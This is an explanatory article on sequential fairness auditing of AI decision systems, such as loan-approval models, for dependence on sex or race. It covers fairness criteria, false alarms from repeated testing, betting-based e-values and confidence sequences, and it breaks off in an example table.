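# Sequential auditing of AI decision systems for dependence on protected attributes

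## What does it mean for an AI decision system to depend on a protected attribute?

Sequential auditing of an AI decision system means checking its decisions about people one by one, as they arrive, for signs of dependence on a protected attribute. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, race or age, on which law or policy restricts unequal treatment. Lenders, employers, schools and courts use software that scores or sorts people, and researchers have mostly judged its fairness once, on a fixed dataset. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that this approach suits deployed systems poorly because they make decisions one after another about a population that may change, sometimes because of earlier decisions by the same system. A sequential auditor can report dependence as soon as the evidence is strong, provided the statistical test allows for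 repeated checking.

Suppose a lender uses a model to approve or refuse loan applications. An auditor sees each applicant's sex and the decision, and this growing record is the data stream. The decision is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The model usually bases it on a score between 0 and 1, such as an estimated chance of repayment, and approves anyone whose score is above a threshold. The true outcome is what the score is meant to predict, here whether the applicant would repay. The lender learns this late, and usually never learns it for applicants it refused. In the notation of *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), A is the protected attribute, Y is the true outcome and Ŷ is the prediction, which in this example is the decision.

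### Independence and equal rates

The plainest sense in which a decision can fail to depend on sex is statistical independence: learning an applicant's sex tells the auditor nothing about the chance of approval. Formally, for every decision d and every group a,

P(Ŷ = d and A = a) = P(Ŷ = d) × P(A = a).

Conditional independence is the same requirement applied within subgroups of the population. The decision Ŷ is independent of sex A given the true outcome Y if, among people with the same true outcome, knowing a person's sex does not help predict the decision.

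With two possible decisions and two groups, the formula stands for four equations, and equal approval rates are enough to satisfy them all. Suppose the model approves men and women at the same rate p. The overall approval rate is a weighted average of the two group rates, so it is also p. The chance that a random applicant is an approved woman is then p times the share of women, which is the product the formula requires, and the same holds for approved men. Refusals happen at rate 1 − p in both groups, so they factor in the same way. Conversely, if decisions are independent of group, each group's approval rate equals the overall rate, so the two group rates are equal. An auditor of yes-or-no decisions can therefore check for independence by comparing only the two approval rates.

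Scores can depend on gender even when men and women have the same average score. If every man scores 0.5, while half the women score 0.1 and half score 0.9, both groups average 0.5. But a system that approves anyone scoring at least 0.6 would approve half the women and none of the men.

### Four criteria on one set of decisions

The invented counts below cover 100 men and 100 women. For now, these 200 people are the whole population, so the counts have no sampling error.

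| Applicants | Men approved | Women approved |
|---|---|---|
| Higher income, would repay | 38 of 40 | 26 of 28 |
| Higher income, would default | 7 of 20 | 4 of 12 |
| Lower income, would repay | 7 of 10 | 10 of 12 |
| Lower income, would default | 3 of 30 | 5 of 48 |
| All | 55 of 100 | 45 of 100 |

Statistical parity (or demographic parity) holds when Ŷ is unconditionally independent of A, meaning that favourable decisions are equally frequent in every group. Here the model approves 55% of men and 45% of women. The gap between these rates, written Δ, is 0.10, so statistical parity fails.

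Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed two criteria that also use the true outcome, Y. Equal opportunity requires the rate of favourable decisions to be the same across groups among people whose true outcome is positive. The lender approves 45 of the 50 men who would repay and 36 of the 40 women who would repay, so both rates are 90% and equal opportunity holds. Equalised odds is stricter. It requires Ŷ and A to be independent given Y, so it also compares the people who would default. The lender approves 10 of the 50 men who would default (20%) and 9 of the 60 women who would default (15%), so equalised odds fails.

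Conditional statistical parity compares people who are alike on factors someone has judged legitimate. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) gives the example of Black and white defendants with the same number of prior convictions. For the lender, the factor might be income. In the higher income band, the model approves 45 of 60 men and 30 of 40 women, which is 75% of each. In the lower band, it approves 10 of 40 men and 15 of 60 women, which is 25% of each. The criterion holds, and the ten-point gap in overall approval rates arises entirely because more men are in the higher band.

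Researchers disagree about which criterion should count. Hardt and colleagues, following earlier work, criticise statistical parity for two reasons. A lender can satisfy it by choosing carefully among men and carelessly among women, as long as it approves the same percentage of each. Statistical parity can also rule out a perfect model. In the table, 50 men and 40 women would repay, so a lender who approved exactly those people would have the same ten-point gap in approval rates as before. Equal opportunity and equalised odds always permit a perfect model.

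However, these criteria ignore what caused the true outcome. If women default more often because other lenders charged them more, a criterion based on default includes the effect of those higher charges. Conditional statistical parity raises a similar concern about the factor it conditions on. A lender could discriminate by giving income far more weight than repayment justifies, and an auditor who compares only people of equal income would miss it.

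An auditor usually cannot avoid choosing between these definitions by requiring all of them. Suppose equalised odds holds, so that the model approves a share t of those who would repay and a share f of those who would default, regardless of sex. With the repayment rates in the table, the approval rate is 0.5t + 0.5f for men and 0.4t + 0.6f for women. The difference is 0.1(t − f), which is zero only when t equals f, meaning that the decisions are unrelated to repayment. As long as repayment rates differ between the groups, any useful model must violate either statistical parity or equalised odds.

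Trained models can also meet one criterion and fail another, so a verdict of "fair" means little unless the auditor names the criterion. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) built neural networks that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and measured the gaps between men and women. They set the tolerance, the largest acceptable gap, at 0.05. On Adult, a standard benchmark dataset, a model trained to respect statistical parity had a gap of 0.004 by that criterion and 0.323 by equal opportunity. On data from the American Community Survey, another model failed statistical parity with a gap of 0.082 but passed equal opportunity with a gap of 0.001.

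### The audit as a hypothesis test

In practice, an auditor sees only a sample of a system's decisions, and a sample can show a gap by chance. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) treats the audit as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis, which the test tries to reject, is that the system meets the chosen criterion. The auditor receives two streams of model outputs, which have the same mean if the null hypothesis is true. The paper's own method has an imaginary gambler bet against the system's fairness, but other tests can use the same set-up.

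The fairness criterion determines which people belong in each stream. Statistical parity compares all men with all women. Equal opportunity compares only the men and women who would repay, and conditional statistical parity compares men and women in the same income band. Equalised odds needs two comparisons, one among repayers and one among defaulters. When the outputs are scores, equal means are a weaker requirement than independence, as the example with the threshold of 0.6 shows.

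A test can make two kinds of error. It can reject a true null hypothesis and so flag a system that meets the criterion. The probability of this error is the false alarm rate, which the auditor keeps at or below a level α, often 0.05. The test can also miss a real violation. Power is the probability that the test rejects the null hypothesis when it is false, and it grows with the size of the gap and the amount of data.

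Many tests report a p-value, which is the probability of getting data at least as far from the null hypothesis as the observed data if that hypothesis were true. Suppose the 200 applicants in the table are a random sample from a much larger pool. The textbook comparison of two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.16, so a lender with equal approval rates would produce a gap at least this large roughly one time in six. At α = 0.05, the auditor does not reject the null hypothesis. The same approval rates among 1,000 men and 1,000 women would give a p-value below one in 100,000.

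The p-value of 0.16 is not the probability that the lender treats the sexes alike, and the failure to reject does not show that it does. If the true approval rates were 55% and 45%, a test on 100 men and 100 women would have power of only about 29%. With 1,000 of each, power exceeds 99%.

All of this assumes that the auditor fixed the sample size beforehand. In a sequential audit, data collection ends at a stopping time, which the auditor chooses using only the data seen so far. For example, the auditor can stop when the gap first exceeds 20 points after 50 applicants, but not just before the gap starts to shrink, because that would require knowing the future. The false alarm rate must therefore cover the whole audit. Chugg and colleagues require that the probability of ever rejecting a true null hypothesis, at any point in an audit with no set end, be at most α, which an ordinary p-value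 does not guarantee.

### Dependence, cause and unlawful discrimination

Even if an auditor correctly rejects the hypothesis that men and women have equal approval rates, the model may not have used the applicant's sex. A model that never receives a protected attribute can often reconstruct it from other inputs that are each only slightly informative. Even if the model does not reconstruct it, its approval rates will still reflect differences in income or debt between men and women.

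Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 American credit-risk scores from 2003 to work out what a lender would do under various rules. A race-blind lender applies one threshold to everybody. Under that rule, Black borrowers who would not have defaulted were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones, so the rule fails equal opportunity. To reach statistical parity on the same data, the lender has to set a separate threshold for each race. Whether a system uses race as an input is therefore a separate question from whether its outcomes satisfy a given fairness criterion.

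An auditor cannot determine why a gap arose by collecting more data of the same kind. Hardt and colleagues prove this with two hypothetical scenarios in which the attribute A is −1 or +1 with equal probability.

- In one world, repayment rates differ between the groups, and a feature such as financial activity reflects repayment but has no other connection to A. The most accurate score adds A itself to that feature, which looks like profiling.
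- In the other world, wealth differs between the groups, and repayment depends on wealth alone. The most accurate score is simply wealth.

In both worlds, the scores of group a follow the same mixture of two bell curves, centred at a + 1 and a − 1. The chance of repayment at each score is also the same. Attribute, outcome and score therefore have the same joint distribution in both worlds, so any test that uses only these three must give the same result for the profiler and for the lender who looks at wealth. Seeing the input features as well does not help unless the auditor makes causal assumptions.

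Whether a disparity is unlawful is a separate question. Lawyers use the term disparate impact when a rule that appears neutral disadvantages one group more than others, and its legality depends on the statute and the period. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, a final rule of 22 April 2026 removed the regulation's "effects test" and stated that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. On the CFPB's reading, a gap in approval rates is not in itself a violation, however strong the statistical evidence for it. The Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), gives 21 July 2026 as the rule's effective date. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*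 (Rouzer, 2026) announced a lawsuit challenging the change, brought by the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development corporations.

### Who audits, and with what access

The auditor may be a regulator, an outside researcher, a firm hired by the lender or the lender's own compliance staff. Some auditors observe real decisions, while others submit test profiles and record the results. Outsiders rarely get the model's parameters or training data, and many see only its decisions. Those are enough to test for statistical parity if the auditor also knows each applicant's group. Testing for equal opportunity also requires the true outcomes.

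Seeing a model's scores can shorten an audit, but not reliably. Pitsiorlas and colleagues audited one model trained on the American Community Survey that had a statistical parity gap of 0.092. On average, they needed 2,349 queries when they saw only decisions, 2,157 when they saw scores, and 708 when they saw logits, the raw numbers that a model produces before converting them into probabilities. When they audited the same model for equal opportunity, they usually reached a verdict with decisions alone but mostly did not with logits. The comparison is also inexact because an audit of scores or logits tests for a gap in their averages rather than a gap in approvals.

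With internal records, an auditor can check whether sex is an input and which version of the model made each decision, which outputs alone can't reveal. Determining whether another input is a proxy for sex is harder, and still requires a causal argument about where that input comes from.

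## How can an auditor check every new result without raising the false alarm rate?

Suppose the auditor's test on 200 loan applicants gives a p-value of 0.16, as in the lender example, so she randomly samples 200 more and tests all 400. Each test on its own has a false alarm rate of 5%. But she collects more data only when the first test finds nothing, so a lender who approves men and women at equal rates has to pass both tests, and the chance of at least one false alarm is about 8%. Xu, Liu and Sutherland (2026), in *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing*, describe the same mistake in a drug trial, where the organisers get an inconclusive result from 100 patients and repeat the test a month later with 200.

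### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

Statisticians call each check of accumulating data a look. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) tabulated the false alarm rate when someone repeats a 5% test at equal intervals and stops at the first significant result. The table below gives those rates, the stricter threshold that Pocock found would bring the overall rate back to 5%, and the threshold obtained by dividing 0.05 by the number of looks.

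| Looks | False alarm rate with p < 0.05 at each look | Pocock's corrected threshold | 0.05 divided equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 0.0294 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 14% | 0.0158 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 19% | 0.0106 | 0.005 |
| 20 | 25% | 0.0075 | 0.0025 |

If an auditor tests a growing sample 100 times, the false alarm rate is 37%. A simulation by Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, gave 37.6%. Five looks at one growing sample have a lower false alarm rate than five tests on separate samples (14% against 23%), because each look mostly re-examines data that have already passed.

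An auditor who keeps testing forever is certain to raise a false alarm. Suppose she tests after 100 applicants, then after 10,000, then after a million, multiplying the sample by 100 each time. At every look 99% of the data are new, so the result is almost independent of the one before. Even if all the earlier looks found nothing, she has at least a 4.8% chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis at this one. Her chance of getting through k such looks without a false alarm is therefore at most 0.952 to the power k, which shrinks to zero as k grows, and adding looks in between cannot raise it. The false alarm rate climbs slowly because the samples needed are so large. Pocock's figure for 1,000 equally spaced looks is 53%.

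### Planning the looks in advance

The simplest repair is to split α across the looks. If look k uses the threshold α<sub>k</sub>, the chance of a false alarm at one or more looks is at most the sum of all the α<sub>k</sub>, so the auditor only has to keep that sum at or below α. *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (2024) traces this rule to Boole's inequality, and the equal split is the Bonferroni correction. The rule is safe however the looks overlap, but it is stricter than necessary. For ten looks at α = 0.05, the equal split requires p < 0.005, while Pocock's calculation, which takes the overlap into account, allows 0.0106. An auditor who wants no limit on the number of looks can use the threshold α/(k(k + 1)) at look k, which gives the series α/2, α/6, α/12 and so on, adding up to exactly α. The thresholds have to shrink because, as the same paper shows, no constant threshold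 works for a test without an end.

Pocock's rule uses the same threshold at every look at the data, and the organisers choose the number of looks beforehand. He worked through a trial of two drug combinations for advanced lymphoma as if its organisers had planned five looks. By the fifth, 31 of 59 patients on one treatment and 23 of 67 on the other had responded, which gives a p-value of about 0.04. That would have been significant in a single planned test. The threshold for five looks is 0.0158, and Pocock judged the result interesting but inconclusive.

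O'Brien and Fleming's 1979 rule is very strict at early looks and relaxes later. According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs*, Pocock compares the standardised difference (the observed difference divided by its standard error) with a constant, while O'Brien and Fleming use a constant divided by the square root of the amount of data. For five equally spaced looks, the p-value must be below about 0.000005 at the first look, 0.0013 at the second, 0.0084 at the third, 0.023 at the fourth and 0.041 at the last. Stopping early is nearly impossible unless the difference is huge, but the threshold at the last look is only slightly stricter than the 0.05 of a single test.

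Both rules assume a fixed number of looks. Alpha spending, which Lan and DeMets introduced in 1983, relaxes this assumption. The auditor fixes a total sample size and a function that sets how much of α she may spend by the time a given share of the sample has arrived. With the simplest function, a straight line, and α = 0.05, she may spend 0.015 by the time she has 30% of the data, so a first look at that point has a threshold of 0.015. If she next looks at 50%, she may have spent 0.025 in total, so she sets the second threshold to make the probability of no false alarm at the first look and one at the second equal to 0.010. She can choose when to look as the audit proceeds, but the choice can't depend on whether the latest results looked promising, and she can't extend the audit once she has spent all of α.

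Medicine adopted these designs. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, report that American and European drug regulators endorsed them, with spending functions chosen in advance, in guidance that first appeared in 1998. But trial monitors do not always follow a strict plan. Peter Armitage, a medical statistician who did much to bring sequential methods into trials, later sat on the committees that monitor them. In a 2013 interview, *The evolution of ways of deciding when clinical trials should stop recruiting*, he said that in the 1980s he mostly did not try to apply a strict sequential plan, largely because nobody could predict when the interim analyses would happen. An auditor of a live lending system is likely to have the same difficulty, since a complaint or a news story can prompt an unplanned look at the data.

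### Wald's test

An older method, the sequential probability ratio test, lets an auditor check the results after every observation. Armitage inspected munitions during the Second World War, when it made sense to pass or fail a batch of fuses on a small first sample if the answer was already clear. Abraham Wald generalised this idea into the test.

Suppose years of records show that the lender approves 55% of men. The null hypothesis is that it approves 55% of women too, and the alternative is that it approves 45%. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the decisions seen so far under the alternative, divided by their probability under the null hypothesis. It starts at 1. Every refusal of a woman multiplies it by 0.55/0.45, or 11/9, and every approval multiplies it by 9/11. Wald's rule is to reject the null hypothesis when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α and to accept it when the ratio falls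 to β/(1 − α), where α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm and β is the acceptable chance of missing the alternative. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.10, these limits are 18 and about 0.105. The auditor therefore rejects as soon as refusals outnumber approvals by 15, and accepts as soon as approvals outnumber refusals by 12. The actual rates of false alarms and misses are 4.5% and 8.6%.

For two fully specified hypotheses, no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than the sequential probability ratio test. Even so, clinical trials rarely used it. For independent decisions, the test eventually stops with probability 1, but nobody can say beforehand how long it will take, and it takes longest when the truth lies between the two hypotheses. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests that trials may have rarely used the test because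 it goes on forever in that case, which is too strong. If the true approval rate for women is 50%, the auditor needs 180 women on average, compared with 108 at 55% and 127 at 45%.

The more serious obstacle for a fairness audit is that Wald's test requires the auditor to specify the rate under each hypothesis in advance. The hypothesis that men and women have equal approval rates does not specify the common rate, and the auditor usually has no particular alternative in mind.

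### A game that is fair when the null hypothesis is true

Anytime-valid tests don't require the auditor to specify an alternative hypothesis, but they keep the part of Wald's method that makes constant checking safe. That part is easiest to understand if we treat the likelihood ratio as money.

An imaginary gambler starts with $1. Before each decision about a woman, she stakes 2/11 of her wealth on a refusal at odds of 11 to 9, which are fair if the lender refuses 45% of women. A refusal multiplies her wealth by 11/9, and an approval multiplies it by 9/11. Her wealth then equals Wald's likelihood ratio. The share she stakes is the betting fraction, λ, which she may change before every decision.

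If the null hypothesis is true, the average multiplier is

0.45 × 11/9 + 0.55 × 9/11 = 0.55 + 0.45 = 1.

Her expected wealth after the next decision therefore equals her present wealth, whatever has happened so far. A process with this property is called a martingale, and a test martingale is one that also starts at 1 and never goes below zero. In a supermartingale, the expected next value is at most the present one. Supermartingales cover both fair and unfavourable games, so they are useful when the null hypothesis includes many possibilities. For example, if the hypothesis is that the lender approves at least 55% of women and the true rate is 60%, the same bets multiply the gambler's wealth by 0.98 on average, and the test is still valid even though she can expect to lose money.

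Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits how lucky she can get. If M<sub>t</sub> is her wealth after t decisions and the null hypothesis is true, then

P(M<sub>t</sub> ≥ 1/α at some time t) ≤ α.

Suppose the gambler stops betting when her wealth first reaches 1/α, or after n decisions if it never does. Stopping is the same as staking nothing from then on, so it can't turn a fair or unfavourable game into a favourable one, and her expected final wealth is still at most $1. Her wealth is also never negative, so by Markov's inequality the chance that she reaches 1/α within n decisions is at most α. For α = 0.05, if she had more than a 5% chance of finishing with $20 or more, her expected final wealth would exceed $1. The bound is the same for every n, so it also holds for an audit without an end.

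In the lending example, the result can be checked directly. Her wealth first passes $20 when refusals lead approvals by 15, because (11/9)<sup>15</sup> is 20.3. If the lender really approves 55% of women, the chance that refusals ever lead by 15 in an unlimited stream of applicants is (9/11)<sup>15</sup>, or 4.9%. Designers of industrial control charts work with the average run length, which is the mean time to a false alarm. Even a long average run length is a weaker guarantee, because those charts eventually give a false alarm.

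Chugg and colleagues use the same threshold of 1/α for a fairness audit and bet on the difference between the two groups' outputs, so the auditor doesn't need to know the men's approval rate.

### E-values and e-processes

An e-value is a nonnegative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 whenever the null hypothesis is true. The gambler's wealth after 100 decisions is an e-value, and so is an ordinary significance test. Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, write a test at level α as an e-value that equals 1/α if the test rejects and 0 if it does not. At α = 0.05, this is a bet of the whole dollar on an event with a 5% chance, at a payout of $20. Repeated testing raises the false alarm rate because an auditor whose first test fails to reject has lost her dollar, and she bets money she doesn't have when she tests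 again.

An e-process is a running measure of evidence that is an e-value at every stopping time, a stronger requirement than being an e-value at every fixed sample size. An ordinary test's all-or-nothing payout has an expected value of 1 at each of ten planned looks. But if the auditor stops at the first look that rejects, she collects $20 with probability 0.19, so her expected payout is $3.80. By the argument above, the gambler's wealth has an expected value of at most 1 however she decides when to stop.

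E-processes are usually built from supermartingales, but Clerico (2026), in *Sequential testing of conditionally constrained hypotheses*, notes that for some null hypotheses every test supermartingale is powerless while other e-processes work. When the hypothesis concerns the average of each new observation given the past, as in the usual comparison of group averages, he proves that for any e-process there is a sequence of simple bets whose wealth is at least as high at every moment on every possible record of data. The bets therefore reject the hypothesis no later than the e-process does. Since every anytime-valid test amounts to waiting for some e-process to reach a threshold, an auditor who compares averages can restrict herself to betting.

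Ville's inequality gives the thresholds of 20 for α = 0.05 and 100 for α = 0.01. Like a p-value, wealth does not give the odds that the lender treats women differently, which also depend on how plausible the claim was to begin with. Patra and Jha warn against treating an e-value of 20 as if it were only as much evidence as a p-value of 0.05. An e-value of 20 is usually harder to get.

An auditor who has to report a p-value can use 1 divided by the highest wealth so far, which is valid at every moment. The e-value, however, is the current wealth. If the gambler's wealth rose to $12 and then fell to $3, her e-value is 3, not 12, because the moment of a peak is not a stopping time.

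### Confidence sequences

A test only determines whether there is enough evidence of a gap. Usually the auditor also wants to know how large the gap is, and she can get this from many games played at once. For every candidate approval rate θ between 0 and 1, she runs a game on the same decisions that would be fair if θ were the true rate. She discards θ once wealth in its game reaches 1/α. The candidates left at time t form the set

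C<sub>t</sub> = {θ : M<sub>s</sub>(θ) < 1/α for every s ≤ t}.

The game for the true rate is fair, so by Ville's inequality the probability that the auditor ever discards the true rate is at most α. The sets C<sub>t</sub> therefore form a confidence sequence, meaning that with probability at least 1 − α they all contain the true rate. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (Sokolova and Sokolov, 2026) builds intervals for a treatment effect in this way. The same construction works for a gap between groups, with a game for each candidate gap.

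The intervals in a confidence sequence are wider than ordinary ones. Suppose the lender has approved 45 of the first 100 women. The ordinary 95% interval for its approval rate is 35% to 55%, but it is valid only if the auditor planned to stop at 100. If the gambler in each game instead spreads her first dollar evenly over all the possible alternative rates, the confidence sequence gives 30% to 61%, or a somewhat narrower interval if the auditor has already ruled out some of those rates. After 450 approvals among 1,000 women, the ordinary interval is 42% to 48% and the confidence sequence gives 40% to 51%.

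### Adding evidence from a later audit

Suppose an audit's funding runs out when the gambler's wealth is $5, well short of the $20 needed to reject at α = 0.05. A year later, a newly funded second auditor starts again from $1, uses new applicants and finishes with $4.50. Multiplying the two results gives 22.5, which is the wealth in dollars the gambler would have if she had carried her $5 over, and is enough to reject.

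Multiplication is valid on one condition. If the null hypothesis is true, the second e-value must have an expected value of at most 1 given everything that happened in the first audit. The decision to run a second audit can depend on the first result, and so can its size and its betting strategy. But the second auditor can't reuse applicants from the first audit as if they were new, and she can't leave out an audit that lost money. If a third one ends at 0.5, the total drops to 11.25. (A rejection declared at 22.5 would still stand, because Ville's inequality covers the first crossing.)

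When two teams analyse the same applicants, their e-values are not independent, so the product is not a valid measure of their joint evidence. Koobs and Koning note that the average remains valid however strongly the e-values depend on each other. If the teams reach 30 and 6 on the same data, their joint evidence is the average, 18, rather than the product, 180.

*Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) models a regulator who multiplies evidence in this way. After each drug trial, the regulator computes an e-value against the hypothesis that the drug falls short of a required standard, and the developer decides whether to pay for another trial. The regulator approves the drug when the product of these e-values reaches a threshold fixed at the start. The developer has an incentive to continue until the drug is approved, but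 a drug below the standard still has at most the chosen probability of ever being approved. A series of audits has the same structure, except that the party who wants to continue may be a campaigner hoping to find a gap.

Successive audits also have to test the same claim. Sokolova and Sokolov caution that successive medical studies rarely test exactly the same claim, because their populations and definitions shift. If the lender retrained its model between the two audits, the product of 22.5 is evidence against the hypothesis that both versions met the criterion, but it does not establish which version failed.

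### What the guarantee assumes

The gambler must fix each bet before she sees the observation she is betting on, but she can use everything earlier to choose it, including her own wins and losses. Suppose the auditor instead records 100 decisions, works out which constant betting fraction would have made the most money on them, and reports the resulting wealth. If the null hypothesis is true, that wealth averages about $13 instead of $1, and Ville's inequality no longer applies. It is easier to break the rule by accident in less obvious ways, such as excluding an applicant as an outlier after seeing the decision, or choosing the fairness criterion after seeing which one is making money. For clinical trials, Sokolova and Sokolov recommend writing down exactly what information was available at each look. A similar log would let someone else check an audit.

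The other assumption is that the game is fair when the system meets the criterion. In the lending example, that required the men's approval rate to be 55%. If the records are wrong and the lender approves 53% of both sexes, it satisfies statistical parity, but the bets favour the gambler. Her chance of eventually reaching $20 is about 16%, so an error of two percentage points in the benchmark has more than tripled the false alarm rate. Collecting more data doesn't help, because every further bet also favours her. The game also requires each woman's chance of approval to be 55% given all the earlier decisions, which fails if, for example, the lender refuses everyone for a week after a run of defaults.

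### The price in power

An auditor who plans a single test is usually more likely to detect a gap at that sample size than one who checks after every result. In the lending example, a planned one-sided test on about 210 women has a 90% chance of detecting an approval rate of 45% instead of 55%. The gambler reaches $20 within the same 210 women about 79% of the time. But if the audit can continue, she is certain to reach $20 eventually, and she needs 150 women on average.

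That comparison favors the gambler because she happens to bet on exactly the right alternative. If the true rate is 52%, the lender still approves more women than it refuses, but a gambler who keeps staking 2/11 on refusals has only a 30% chance of ever reaching $20. With a smaller stake, she would eventually reach it. The choice of bet never affects the false alarm rate, but it can greatly affect power.

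Sokolova and Sokolov simulated a trial with up to 200 patients in each of two arms and 20 planned looks, where 30% of patients responded to the control and 45% to the treatment. With the false alarm rate held at 2.5%, an O'Brien–Fleming-type boundary detected the difference in 86.1% of trials and betting in 72.3%. Both used about 140 patients per arm on average. They had tuned the boundary to those 20 looks. They recommend such designs when the schedule is fixed, and e-values when looks are irregular or the study might be extended. Even with a fixed schedule, betting has the advantage that Ville's inequality is exact at any sample size, whereas the usual boundaries rely on a normal approximation that can be poor at an early look with few people.

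The simulation by Patra and Jha shows a larger loss of power. With 200 people per group, their e-value procedure had about 21% power, against 52% for a single planned test. It gave false alarms in only 2.2% of studies over 100 looks, well under the allowed 5%, partly because an open-ended test reserves some of its false alarm allowance for looks that never happen. Chugg and colleagues recover some of the unused allowance with a final random draw. If the audit has to end before wealth reaches 1/α, the auditor draws a number U uniformly between 0 and 1 and rejects if wealth is at least U/α. Wealth of 10 at α = 0.05 then leads to rejection half the time. The auditor can do this only once, and Chugg and colleagues advise against it if more data might come.

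*Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) suggests that much of this loss of power comes from the particular bets people use. It constructs anytime-valid tests by predicting what a planned fixed-sample test will decide, and finds that they need a maximum sample only about 2% larger to match the planned test's power. In one example, the planned test had power of 0.90, the predictive test 0.91 and a standard e-process 0.44. Something like this is possible because the probability under the null hypothesis, given the data so far, that the planned test will reject becomes a test martingale when divided by α. The martingale starts at 1 and, when the planned sample is complete, equals 1/α if the planned test rejects and 0 if it doesn't. An auditor can therefore check the result after every decision with almost no loss of power, provided she can name a maximum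 sample size and her null hypothesis is specific enough to calculate that probability. But if the planned test does not reject, her wealth ends at zero, so she has nothing left to bet with if she wants to extend the audit.

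## How is a gap between two groups tested as decisions arrive?

Chugg and colleagues have the imaginary gambler bet on the difference between a man's decision and a woman's. This difference averages zero if the lender approves men and women equally often, whatever the approval rate. The gambler again starts with $1, and each round has five steps.

1. Before seeing the next two decisions, she fixes a betting fraction λ. A positive λ is a bet that the man will do better, and a negative λ is a bet on the woman.
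2. She takes the next man's decision and the next woman's, and subtracts the second from the first. The difference g is 1 if the lender approves only the man, −1 if it approves only the woman, and 0 if it treats them alike.
3. She multiplies her wealth by 1 + λg.
4. If her wealth has reached 1/α, the auditor stops and rejects the hypothesis of equal approval rates.
5. Otherwise she uses g to choose a new λ and moves on to the next pair.

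Under the null hypothesis the average multiplier is 1 + λ × 0 = 1, so the game is fair. Her wealth can't go below zero if λ is between −1 and 1. The same steps work for scores between 0 and 1, where g can be any number from −1 to 1. The two decisions in a pair can also depend on each other, for instance because the same loan officer entered both applications.

The basic version of the test assumes that applicants are sampled randomly and that each group's approval rate stays constant. It tests whether the two rates are exactly equal. Chugg and colleagues extend it to handle weighted samples, approval rates that change over time, and a tolerance for small gaps.

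### How much to bet

Suppose the lender really approves 60% of men and 45% of women. In 33% of pairs (0.60 × 0.55) it approves only the man, in 18% (0.40 × 0.45) only the woman, and in the other 49% it treats them alike. Wealth is a product of many multipliers, so its logarithm is a sum, and its long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of the multiplier. For a constant bet λ, this average is

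0.33 ln(1 + λ) + 0.18 ln(1 − λ).

It is largest at λ = (0.33 − 0.18)/(0.33 + 0.18), or about 0.29, where log wealth grows by 0.0224 per pair. Reaching $20 requires log wealth of ln 20, or 3.00, which takes roughly 134 pairs. (The average audit is slightly longer, because wealth usually jumps past $20 instead of landing on it.)

A two-sided test at α = 0.05 with a sample size fixed in advance needs about 173 people per group for 80% power against the same gap. The gambler who always bets 0.29 needs fewer than 173 pairs on average, but some of her audits run much longer, and she reaches $20 by the 173rd pair only about three times in four.

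A bad choice of λ can keep the test from detecting a real gap. *Sequential Kernelized Independence Testing* (2022), which tests whether two variables are related, warns that wealth under a constant bet can grow too slowly or shrink to nothing even when the null hypothesis is false. In the lending example, a gambler who bets only λ = 0.05 needs about 436 pairs. One who always bets more than about 0.55 eventually loses nearly all her wealth, even though the gap is real and she is betting on the correct side.

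### Learning the bet from earlier pairs

The best λ depends on the approval rates, which the auditor doesn't know. Chugg and colleagues therefore learn it with the online Newton step, a rule that Cutkosky and Orabona (2018), in *Black-Box Reductions for Parameter-free Online Learning in Banach Spaces*, adapted to betting. It comes from asking, after each pair, whether a slightly larger λ would have earned more. The latest pair adds ln(1 + λ<sub>t</sub>g<sub>t</sub>) to log wealth, and the slope of this term with respect to λ is

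z<sub>t</sub> = g<sub>t</sub> / (1 + λ<sub>t</sub>g<sub>t</sub>).

If the lender approved only the man, the slope is positive and λ should rise. Newton's method divides a slope by the curvature, and the second derivative of the same term is exactly −z<sub>t</sub>². The sum of the squared slopes therefore measures how sharply log wealth bends, which gives the update

λ<sub>t+1</sub> = λ<sub>t</sub> + 2.22 × z<sub>t</sub> / (1 + z<sub>1</sub>² + … + z<sub>t</sub>²).

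The constant is 2/(2 − ln 3). The gambler starts with λ = 0 and moves any bet outside [−1/2, 1/2] to the nearer endpoint. Because the denominator keeps growing, a single pair moves λ less over time.

Anyone who programs the test from the papers should check the signs, because two of the papers print the rule for updating λ with a sign error. Cutkosky and Orabona derive the rule for a game that multiplies wealth by 1 − λg, so they subtract the step. If the multiplier is 1 + λg, the step must be added. *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2021), which describes the general method that the fairness test adapts, uses the plus sign in the multiplier but still subtracts the step, and this moves λ in the wrong direction. Chugg and colleagues print the step correctly but put a minus sign in front of the old λ. Followed literally, their rule makes the gambler switch sides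 after every pair, so her wealth doesn't grow. Their plots show wealth growing, so their software presumably uses a correct version. Both errors destroy the test's power, but its false alarm guarantee still holds.

Here is an invented run of ten pairs with the correct update. The last column shows a gambler who knew the best constant bet in advance.

| Pair | Man | Woman | g | Learned λ | Wealth, learned λ | Wealth, λ = 0.29 |
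|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approved | refused | 1 | 0 | $1.00 | $1.29 |
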